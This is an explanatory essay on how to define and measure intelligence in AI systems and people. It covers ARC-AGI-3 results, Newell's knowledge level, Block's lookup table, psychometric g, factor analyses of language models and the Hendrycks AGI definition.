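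A test from outside ARC Prize gives some evidence of such training. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored about 30% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 about 20%, but the two were statistically tied on Witness. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thought the results fitted training on the genre, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

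Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result might be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although it was far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Most likely, Opus 5 became somewhat better at learning unfamiliar games in general and much better at games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to its score.

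A test measures learning best when its format is new and developers have had little chance to train for it. ARC-AGI-3 met both conditions in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%. But if those models also lost their reasoning after each move, as GPT-5.6 Sol later did, their scores reflect poor memory as well as poor learning, and nobody has separated the two effects.

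## Tactical use of knowledge

A driver who knows a bridge is closed may still head for it out of habit. Under the three-part definition, this is a failure of tactics. To grade a choice, a tester has to know what the system was trying to do, what it knew, and which action was best given both.

### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, gave the best-known account of how to do this in a 1980 lecture, published two years later. He proposed that we can describe a person or a computer by its goals, possible actions and knowledge, and ignore how its brain or program works. He called this level of description the knowledge level. Under the principle of rationality, which connects goals, actions and knowledge, an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. People already reason this way when they expect a friend at a restaurant because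 she knows the address and promised to come.

*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) describes an ideal knowledge-level system. It could hold any amount of knowledge and would use all of it in every choice, so an observer could predict its behaviour from its knowledge and goals. No physical system can do this for a wide range of goals, because its time and memory are limited. Newell therefore treated intelligence as a matter of degree. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021) quotes the definition from Newell's 1990 book: "A system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system."

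Tactical use of knowledge can be scored as the share of decisions in which someone picks the best option, given what they know. Suppose Vera has just moved to a town and knows two ways to walk to work. On seven mornings out of ten she takes the one that should be quicker, given what she knows, so she scores 0.7. Hugo has lived there for 30 years and knows 40 routes, including short cuts Vera has never heard of. If he takes the best route he knows on seven mornings out of ten, he also scores 0.7. He usually arrives sooner, but their scores are equal because Vera's doesn't take into account the routes she doesn't know.

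Rosenbloom and colleagues separate intelligence from generality, which is the range of goals, knowledge and interactions that a system can have. A thermostat whose only knowledge is whether a room is below 20°C, and which can only turn the heating on or off, may take the right action every time. It would then score 1 for intelligence, more than a chess champion who sometimes blunders. Few people would accept that ranking. The three-part definition avoids this problem because it scores distance separately, and the thermostat's distance is close to zero.

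### Grading a choice

Counting good choices favours systems that face few options. Someone who picks at random is right half the time with two options, but only once in 20 times with 20. A tester can correct for this by rescaling the score so that random choice gets 0 and perfect choice gets 1:

$$Q = \frac{s - c}{1 - c},$$

where $s$ is the share of choices the system gets right and $c$ is the share it would get right by chance. A raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.40 with two options and 0.68 with 20.

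The count also treats all mistakes alike. Suppose an investor's information implies that three investments will return £100, £99 and nothing. Choosing the second counts as a failure, just like choosing the third. Grading by expected return would give the second choice 0.99, but then the tester has to know how much the investor values each outcome, not just which one the investor prefers.

Some choices have no correct answer. Newell's example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors. She knows that one hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival, whom he would have to marry, and she can signal which to open. She wants him to live but not to marry the rival. Even a complete account of her knowledge and goals may not determine what she should do, so a tester would have to leave such cases out.

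It is harder to decide how much a system should be expected to work out from what it knows. The rules of chess determine which moves are best in every position, so a beginner who knows the rules has, in principle, everything needed to play perfectly. By that standard, all of a beginner's bad moves are failures of tactics rather than ignorance. A fairer standard is the best choice anyone could find from the same knowledge in the time allowed, but nobody knows what that choice is except in small problems. Testers can instead grade chess moves with a strong program, but the program uses its own knowledge of which positions tend to win, so players will lose marks for lacking that knowledge.

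### Optimisation, adaptation and prediction

Other definitions of intelligence also concern how well a system uses what it has. *What is Intelligence?*, a post by the AI research institute MIRI, defines intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used" and credits the idea to the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Optimisation power is a system's ability to bring about outcomes it prefers. MIRI divides by resources because, when two agents achieve equally good results, the one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent.

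Yudkowsky measures optimisation power in bits. The tester ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system wants them, and counts those at least as good as the one it achieved:

$$\text{power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good}}.$$

An outcome is worth 10 bits if only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Each extra bit halves the chance that a random choice would do as well. A lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 settings, so finding the only one that opens it is worth just under 10 bits.

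As with knowledge, the result depends on how the tester divides up the outcomes. If the tester counts a door that is ajar, half open or wide open as three equally good outcomes, alongside the 999 wrong settings, opening the lock scores only 8.4 bits. Resources also lack a common unit. Suppose one system achieves 10 bits in 5 hours and another 20 bits in 20 hours, and each costs £100. The first achieves twice as many bits per hour, and the second twice as many per pound. MIRI admits that its definition is vague and suggests that a more precise version would fix a standard range of goals and environments and penalise the use of resources.

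Optimisation power doesn't separate knowledge from its use. A thief who works out the combination from worn digits achieves the same 10 bits as an owner who remembers it or a child who guesses it. Dividing by resources puts the owner ahead of the thief, because remembering the combination takes less effort than working it out. This ranking is the wrong way round for judging who reasoned better, though it may be right for someone who wants the door open. MIRI says that people usually care most about performance, such as whether an AI system could replace human workers.

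Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He has explained elsewhere that an intelligent system in this sense has limited memory and processing power, must respond in real time, and has to deal with tasks and information that its designers did not foresee. This excludes an ordinary sorting program, which would get a perfect score under Newell's account. The program's designers gave it a complete method for every list it will receive, so it has no need to learn and learns nothing from the lists it sorts.

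For Newell, limited time and memory prevent a system from being fully intelligent, whereas for Wang, intelligence consists of coping with those limits. Wang's definition is closer to what people admire in a doctor who makes a good decision with half the test results missing. But it is harder to measure, because a tester would have to quantify how little knowledge and time the doctor had as well as how good her decision was.

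Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Chen added the second half because, if only prediction counted, two people who both expect rain would get the same score even if only one of them takes an umbrella. A weather-forecasting system would also count as intelligent, which most people would deny. In another example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time.

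Chen divides the ability to benefit into thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. The first is easy to overlook in Newell's account, where the agent selects an action it knows will work. Both people in the olive story may have known that growers need presses, but only one thought of renting them. Under the three-part definition, the other person's missed opportunity was poor tactics if they could have put the same facts together.

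He also distinguishes between predictions that people reason out from their own knowledge, such as a travel plan, and quick reactions to an event, such as jumping out of a truck's path. He recommends testing the predictions with plenty of time and any necessary background knowledge supplied, and the reactions with little time and only one attempt. Supplying background knowledge would also help in testing tactics, because people would no longer do badly just because they lacked it.

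However, benefit depends on resources and luck as well as good choices. A poor farmer might think of the presses but be unable to afford them. As an example of luck, suppose the chance of rain is 80% and getting soaked is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella. If carrying one counts as 1 unit of inconvenience, leaving it at home has an expected inconvenience of 8 units, so taking it is clearly better. Someone who leaves it at home and stays dry has made a bad choice but benefited from it. To measure tactics, a tester should therefore grade the choice by the information available at the time, not by its outcome.

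### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that tests any definition of intelligence based only on behaviour. Its programmers store every possible conversation of a certain length, say an hour, in which one side always replies sensibly. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line. It could talk as sensibly as a person without doing any reasoning. Block concluded that the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

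Nobody could build the table, because even if the human had only ten possible things to say at each of 50 turns, it would need $10^{50}$ branches, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Block replied that this doesn't matter, because a definition of intelligence should also give the right answer for machines that are possible only in principle.

Block's table scores perfectly on Newell's account. An observer who inferred its knowledge from its conversation would credit it with everything a well-informed person knows, and would never see it use that knowledge badly. The score would be the same for an observer who looked inside and concluded that the machine knows only its stored lines, because it still picks a suitable one every time. Newell considered describing an agent's knowledge as a giant table of actions for every goal and situation, but said an agent has to generate the entries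 as it needs them because the table would have to be infinite, whereas Block's table is finite because he sets a time limit.

Under MIRI's definition, the machine would score close to zero if the tester counts the storage the table needs, but possibly high if the tester counts only the work of finding each line. Wang's definition seems to exclude the machine because it already has all the knowledge it needs, but from outside it appears to adapt. If someone says her name is Zoe, the machine can call her Zoe 20 minutes later, because some stored conversations contain that exchange. To exclude it, Wang has to require that the system itself work out how to respond to new information. Chen could object that the machine predicts nothing, but the quick reactions he describes rely on recognising familiar patterns, and matching a conversation to a stored one is an extreme case of that.

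Newell's measure of tactics therefore cannot distinguish reasoning from looking up answers in a complete table. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers. It matters less when testing real machines across a wide range of choices, because the table soon becomes too large to build. But a table for a narrow test with a few thousand predictable questions fits easily on a phone, so the problem remains for such tests.

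### Able people who choose badly

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied whether people who score well on ability tests also avoid common errors of judgement. In experiments published in 2008, they compared American university students with higher and lower scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam that correlates strongly with IQ. One well-known problem used to study such errors describes a disease that threatens 600 people. Some participants read that a programme would save 200 of them, and others read that 400 would die. People tend to favour the programme more when they read about the lives saved, although the facts are the same.

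Students with higher scores were about as susceptible to this effect as students with lower scores. Stanovich and West found the same for several other biases, including the tendency to judge arguments more favorably when they support one's own side. Ability did help with some tasks, such as judging whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion is plainly false.

According to their explanation, to avoid a bias a person must have learned the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and follow it despite a tempting wrong answer. General ability helps most with following the rule, but many problems contain no hint that a rule is needed. When the same students see both versions of a problem, the conflict is easier to notice, and more able students do somewhat better.

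These experiments show that good judgement is partly separate from what ability tests measure. They are weaker evidence that knowledge is separate from its use, because some students may never have learned the rules of probability or logic that a problem requires. The disease problem is better evidence, since nearly all students already know that saving 200 people out of 600 means losing 400. All the participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, which makes any link between ability and bias harder to detect.

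### Stating the right action and taking another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked models from Gemma2, Google's family of small and medium-sized language models, to write down their reasoning before every choice, and then compared the reasoning with the choices. The task was a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from several buttons, each of which gives a random reward with its own unknown average. It has to decide when to press the best button so far and when to learn more about the others.

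A standard method, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a value and presses the one with the highest. A common version is

$$\text{value} = \bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the button's average reward so far, $n$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. Suppose that after 20 presses a red button has paid 0.5 on average over 16 presses, and a blue one 0.4 over 4. Their values are 1.11 and 1.62, so the method chooses blue, about which it knows less. A button nobody has pressed comes before either.

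Schmied and colleagues told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses, or 3,200 choices. They counted its reasoning as correct if it identified the button with the highest value, which it did 87% of the time. But it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it took the "greedy" action, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper elsewhere gives 64% for greedy actions, and it is unclear whether the percentages refer to all choices or only to those with correct reasoning. If 21% refers to all choices, the share among those with correct reasoning is 24%. On either reading, the model's score for tactics is below 0.25.

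The failure is narrower than that number suggests, because the model's main weakness was exploring too little. It could choose well among options it already had information about. By the researchers' definitions, a greedy action can differ from the best one only while some button remains untried. In separate games with ten buttons, the same model had tried only 6.5 on average by the end, and it rarely tried a new one after the first ten presses. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB.

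Schmied and colleagues reduced the problem by training smaller Gemma2 models with reinforcement learning and giving them an extra point for each untried button they pressed. This raised the share of buttons the models tried from about 50% to 70%. The models may have become better at using what they knew, or they may have learned something new, that exploring is worthwhile, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

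These figures are not a reliable guide to the leading models of 2026. The researchers called for tests of larger models, and GPT-6 Astra's low action counts on ARC-AGI-3, where nobody explains the rules, suggest that it explores efficiently in at least some settings. But the experiment shows that a model can identify the right action in writing and then take a different one, so a tester who only asks questions may overestimate how well a system will act.

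### Whether anyone can list what a system knows

A sceptic could reply that Gemma2 never knew which button to press and had only learned to write the right calculation. Newell's own definition makes this reply hard to dismiss. He defined knowledge by its function, as whatever we have to attribute to an agent so that the principle of rationality predicts its behaviour. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* explains that when the agent is a person, or a program that someone else wrote, the observer has to form a theory of its goals and knowledge that is consistent with it being perfectly rational.

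If observers always explain an agent's actions by adjusting the knowledge and goals they attribute to it, every agent gets a perfect score. Suppose a chess player leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. Perhaps she saw the danger and forgot about it, which is bad tactics. But an observer can also say that she didn't know about the danger, or that she was trying to let a child win, and then her move was the best available. The move alone doesn't show which explanation is true. Programmers have only a partial advantage in judging their own programs. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* notes that they know which facts they meant to build in, but that other facts often get in by accident.

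A tester could not solve the problem by writing a complete list either. Newell pointed out that there is no limit to the true statements someone could make about a single chess position, such as that the queen can take a pawn now, next move, or after the bishop moves. We cannot say in advance which of these a good player will work out.

The objection is less damaging when an observer has many choices to compare. If the player protected her queen from the same threat in nine earlier games, ignorance is a poor explanation for her failure to protect it in the tenth. The observer would have to claim that she forgot the danger just before that move and remembered it afterwards. An account of someone's knowledge also has to predict what they will do next, and an observer who explains every mistake by inventing a new gap in that knowledge will predict badly.

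Testers can also control what a system needs to know by inventing a game, giving every player the same page of rules, and checking that each player can answer questions about those rules before play begins. This removes much of the uncertainty about what each player knows, although some players will still know more about games in general. The questions may also remind players of rules they would otherwise overlook, and can't test skills that people cannot put into words, such as keeping a bicycle upright.

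Inconsistent choices can reveal bad tactics even when the tester doesn't know what the system knows. Suppose a system chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and learns nothing in between. No fixed order of preference fits all three choices, so at least one must be wrong, and the system's score on them cannot exceed two-thirds. The true score may be lower, because checking for inconsistency doesn't detect a bad choice that the system makes every time.

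## The psychometric account and its use on AI systems

Psychologists measure intelligence by giving several tests to many people and studying how the scores vary together. They derive their concept of general ability, *g*, from those patterns alone, so they don't need a list of everything a person knows.

### How psychologists calculate g

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single factor explains the positive correlations between mental tests, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In its simplest form, his model splits a person's score on test $i$ into two parts:

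$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + \sqrt{1-\lambda_i^2}\; e_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the score and $g$ is the person's general ability, both on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The term $e_i$ covers whatever affects that test alone, such as a special skill or luck. The number $\lambda_i$, called the loading, is the correlation between the test and $g$. Since two tests have nothing in common except $g$, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

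$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j.$$

Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, a puzzle test 0.7 and a memory test 0.6. Vocabulary and puzzles then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and memory at 0.48, and puzzles and memory at 0.42.

A psychologist sees only the correlations and has to work backwards to the loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve vocabulary and dividing by the third gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. This is the square of the vocabulary loading, so the loading is 0.8. The other loadings can be found in the same way.

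This calculation doesn't test Spearman's model, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test makes the model testable. If the fourth test's loading is 0.5, it should correlate at 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with puzzles and 0.30 with memory. The model then requires the products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 to be equal, and each is 0.168. If memory and the fourth test actually correlated at 0.50, the products would differ, and the psychologist would conclude that those two tests share something besides *g*. Psychologists find narrower abilities this way.

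Squaring the three original loadings gives 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, which average about 0.50, so *g* accounts for about half the variation in these scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the usual share in people at 40% to 50%. Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variation as possible. This sum also includes some of the variation specific to each test, so the method gives 66% for the same three tests. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

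### What g does not explain

The factor describes how people differ, not how any one person thinks. If everyone were an identical copy of Marie Curie, their scores would differ only by chance, so the correlations would disappear and no psychologist could find *g*, even though everyone could still do physics. Similarly, if a drug raised everyone's score on every test by the same amount, the correlations and loadings would not change.

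The same correlations can also arise without a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small, independent mental processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of these processes. Suppose there are 10,000 equally important processes. The vocabulary test uses a random 6,400 of them, the puzzle test 4,900 and the memory test 3,600. Vocabulary and puzzles will have about 3,136 in common. Dividing this by the geometric mean of 6,400 and 4,900, which is 5,600, gives a correlation of 0.56. The other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42, the same as with one general ability.

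Another rival theory is that abilities start out separate and help one another grow, as when reading improves a child's vocabulary and a better vocabulary makes reading easier. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, which would be something in the mind that causes it, so someone can accept the first while denying the second.

The regularity is well established. Krakauer cites research in which *g* scores from different sets of tests correlated above 0.95, and notes that *g* predicts education, job performance and health. Whatever its cause, *g* does well on Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness.

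### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities

Most psychologists now place *g* at the top of a hierarchy. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, takes its name from three psychologists and puts broad abilities below *g* and more than 80 narrow ones below those. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, which include smell and touch as well as reasoning and memory. Several of them resemble parts of the three-part definition:

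| Broad ability | Typical test | Closest part |
|---|---|---|
| Crystallised knowledge | Defining words | Breadth |
| Quantitative knowledge | Arithmetic | Breadth |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | Breadth |
| Processing speed | Identifying a briefly shown shape | Working speed |
| Fluid reasoning | Raven's matrices | Tactics, loosely |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | Recalling a story later | Learning efficiency, in part |
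| Short-term memory | Repeating a list of digits | None |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally | None |

Fluid reasoning is a loose match because its tests use unfamiliar problems, so they measure how people handle novelty as well as how they use knowledge. A person can also be good at these problems and still choose badly elsewhere, as Stanovich and West's experiments on bias suggest. Difficulty is not in the table because it isn't a separate ability in CHC, and vocabulary and reasoning tests both have easy and hard questions.

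Psychometrics also offers a way to choose weights, which the three-part definition lacks. Factor analysis takes them from the correlations instead of the tester's opinion about how much speed matters. The choice of tests still affects the result. If a psychologist adds five more vocabulary tests to the three in the example, the main factor will shift towards vocabulary. The weights also describe the people who took the tests, and machines might need different ones.

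### Giving an IQ test to a machine

An IQ of 130 means that someone scored higher than about 98% of people of the same age. If an AI system scores 130, about 98% of people would have scored lower. But a psychologist would normally infer much more from a person's score of 130, such as a better than average memory for a story heard the day before. That inference relies on correlations among people, and a machine can solve hard puzzles without being able to remember anything from the day before.

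The questions may also have been in a language model's training data, since books and websites explain the answers to many puzzles of this kind. Psychologists restrict access to their tests because a person who has memorised the answers gets a meaningless score. Training on many similar puzzles can also raise a model's score, as ARC Prize believes happened with its own tests.

Even a new question may measure different abilities in people and machines. An arithmetic problem written in English, for example, mainly measures English skills if the test-taker barely speaks the language. *Position* (2025), which argues for writing new tests for AI instead of reusing human ones, says that a comparison between groups is valid only if the test works equally well for both. This property, measurement invariance, roughly means that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question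 correctly, whichever group they belong to. Nobody can assume it holds between people and language models.

A study by Meyer and colleagues, described in *GYROval* (2026), provides direct evidence that some psychological questionnaires fail this requirement. It covered 56 language models and 29 psychometric instruments. Such questionnaires often include opposing statements, so someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". Scores on the two kinds of statement were negatively correlated in people (−0.69 to −0.82), as expected, but positively correlated in the models (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement, explained 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' responses, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

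Intelligence tests have right answers, so a habit of agreeing would not distort them in the same way. But the study shows that a test can work well for people and measure something quite different in a model. A comparison may still be useful when strict invariance fails. *GYROval* notes that some researchers consider the requirement too strict, and that an established index of human values fails it even between human cultures.

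### Matching definitions for people and machines

Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai proposed matching definitions of human and artificial intelligence in 2024. As ps-wiki's *Intelligence* quotes them, human intelligence is a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" through perception and thought. Artificial intelligence is an artificial system's maximal capacity to do the same through computational algorithms. For testing, they replace the novel goal with a novel task that is standardised, meaning everyone gets it under the same conditions, and has "veridical scoring", meaning an answer is objectively right or wrong.

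The two definitions differ only in the means the system uses, so they come close to meeting Chen's demand that "intelligent" have one meaning for people and machines. Under both, puzzles from a model's training data are a poor test of its intelligence because they are not novel. Gignac and Szodorai suggested that current language models may show "artificial achievement" instead of intelligence, much as Chollet separates skill from the ability to acquire it.

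The word "novel" makes the definitions hard to apply to AI systems. The same puzzle can be new to a person and familiar to a model, and a tester who cannot inspect the training data may not know which it is. "Maximal" is also hard to apply, because a model can take a test a thousand times under different instructions, whereas a person usually takes it once and tries hard. It is unclear how many attempts a tester should make before treating the model's best score as its maximum.

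Gignac and Szodorai also use "general intelligence" differently from AI researchers, who generally mean a level of ability, often the human level. Gignac and Szodorai mean the positive correlations between scores on different tasks, which psychologists find among people of low ability as well as high. A collection of weak AI systems could therefore show general intelligence if those that did better on one task also tended to do better on the others.

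### Factor analysis with language models as the test-takers

Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to 29 language models in 2023 and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac then applied it to 591 models, the number left after they removed near-duplicates and withdrawn models from a set of 3,862 on Hugging Face, a public repository. They used scores on 12 tests covering mathematics, reading, common sense and specialised knowledge.

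The correlations were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

Part of the difference comes from measurement error. People get tired and distracted, and their tests are short, so their scores are inconsistent and correlate less strongly than the underlying abilities do. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the correlation by the geometric mean of the two tests' reliabilities. Ilić and Gignac estimate that human test reliability is 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, and they found a median of 0.97 for the models' tests. Using the middle of each human range, the correction raises the human correlation from about 0.48 to 0.61 and the models' from 0.73 to 0.75. Measurement error therefore explains nearly half the gap. The models' tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, and they included no spatial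 tasks.

The narrower abilities did not match those found in people. Ilić and Gignac expected four CHC abilities, but that model gave impossible results, including negative variances. After trying other structures, they settled on a model with a general factor and one smaller factor that combined specialised knowledge with reading. Scores on law and ethics correlated at 0.98 with scores on health. A language model usually learns both subjects from the same collection of text, whereas a human lawyer may know little medicine.

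It is also unclear what the general factor represents. It correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, although extra parameters brought smaller gains in larger models. Krakauer points out that models, unlike people, are not an independent sample. Developers design each one to improve on earlier ones, train them on overlapping text, and try to raise their scores on known benchmarks. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary in children between 4 and 14 because both increase with age.

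Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. For the 19 with results on all of five benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variation. He then divided the models by release date and compared them on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
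| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that models became more specialised when developers began training them to reason at length. He acknowledges that the data are too few to establish this. Four models can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even in meaningless data. The drop in the first component's share could also come from benchmarks on which the best models all score close to 100%, because the remaining differences are mostly noise and would correlate little with differences on other benchmarks.

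*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers ten benchmarks and 156 models, four times as many models as Krakauer's analysis, and reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation. The paper interprets this as evidence of general capability, but also as a weakness in current testing, because ten benchmarks that measure much the same thing give little more information than one. Factor analysis cannot distinguish between these interpretations. Testers would need to add different kinds of tasks and see whether scores still correlate strongly.

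### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor explains most of the differences between models, a single score can summarise them fairly well. In practice, the difficulty is that old and new models seldom take the same tests, because researchers replace benchmarks once they become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, gets round this with item-response theory, the method Fithian used on METR's tasks. It estimates a capability $C$ for each model and a difficulty $D$ for each benchmark so that the predicted score is

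$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where $a$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 140, another has 160, and $a$ is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. The index therefore gives a model that took only the easier benchmark and scored 73% the same rating as one that took only the harder benchmark and scored 27%. This works only if enough other models have taken both benchmarks to show how much harder one is.

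Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The zero is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Unlike an IQ, the score is not based on rank in a population. It also hides uneven ability, because a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at everything else can get the same score as one that is fairly good throughout.

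### A definition of AGI with ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took the list of abilities from psychology instead of looking for factors among machines. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They used CHC because it rests on more than a century of research and because the major tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it. They left out physical abilities such as touch and motor skill, and gave each of the ten that remained a maximum of 10 points:

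| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (%) | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's zero for memory storage shows why a human IQ score could mislead. The memory tasks include recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation, which most people find far easier than calculus, where GPT-5 got full marks. Both models' speed scores were also uneven, with points for reading, writing and calculating quickly but none for reaction time or tasks such as moving a mouse pointer.

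The definition specifies tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available and reword questions that a model may have seen. But as a result, two evaluators can give the same model different scores. A score of 100% means more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents mastery of everything tested, not just a college degree.

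They admit that equal weights are only one option and that the total can mislead. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to 44%. A system could also score 90% with no long-term memory, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) makes the same complaint about memory and also objects to testing a system only once.

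*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies its family of averages to the same abilities and gives combined scores of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The stricter averages in the family do not work with a score of zero, so the calculation replaces GPT-5's zero for memory with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but the replacement value is arbitrary, and one a thousand times smaller would halve that figure.

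Another dispute is over what counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long inputs as workarounds that hide a weak memory. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* objects that they bar external tools from the memory test but let GPT-5 write out its reasoning, which also uses a strength to make up for a weakness. The post adds that a future AI might consist of several simple parts that are intelligent only together, and might fail a test designed for a single human-like mind. Banning tools makes sense for comparing unaided memory, since psychologists don't let people take notes during a memory test either. But someone who wants to know whether a system can do a job has no reason to ban them.

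*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that using a list that predates the AGI debate prevents developers from passing by choosing only the abilities their systems are good at. It also notes that the definition measures coverage of many fields, not transfer to new conditions. In terms of the three-part definition, the total mostly measures breadth. CHC also divides abilities according to how people differ, so the ten headings may not be the natural ones for machines. Ilić and Gignac looked for four of CHC's divisions among language models and did not find them.

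Scores for newer models would help show how useful the definition is, but in August 2026 the official site of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The definition has not settled public arguments. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes a dispute in September, when Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, who had helped write the ten-ability definition, replied that Huang had given no evidence or definition. Forrester also criticises Marcus for arguing from ten requirements he had set out in a bet instead of from the published definition.

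### Whether g is the right concept for machines

*General intelligence*, on GreaterWrong, presents Yudkowsky's objection that the psychometric approach explains the wrong differences. Researchers who want to understand general intelligence in machines need to know why humans can learn to build dams, prove theorems and send probes to Mars when chimpanzees cannot, whereas *g* describes much smaller differences within one species. Similarly, someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay in the air at all, not whether a central "Fly-Q" explains why some pigeons fly better than others.

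On this argument, *g* is some evidence of general intelligence, since people's abilities would probably not correlate if each subject needed an entirely separate kind of thinking, but the contrast between humans and chimpanzees is much stronger evidence. In a population of identical Marie Curies, *g* would vanish but everyone could still learn physics, which supports the objection.

The objection is strong against the hope that *g* will explain how to build an intelligent machine, but weaker against using factor analysis to compare existing machines. There are now hundreds of language models, made by different developers and with very different abilities. An engineer with hundreds of aircraft could usefully ask whether those that climb faster also fly farther, and a common factor would help to predict how a new aircraft will perform. But the engineer could not place a pigeon on the same scale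 without also testing pigeons and checking that the tests measure the same thing in both.

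## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Factor analysis needs a population of test-takers to produce a score. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to a single agent of any kind, regardless of what other agents exist. They summarized intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defined each part of that summary mathematically.

### From the sentence to the formula

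Legg and Hutter illustrate an environment with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, and the dollar is its reward. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time, but a player who keeps count may notice if they are biased and change the guess. Legg and Hutter believe that almost any game, problem or test can take this form.

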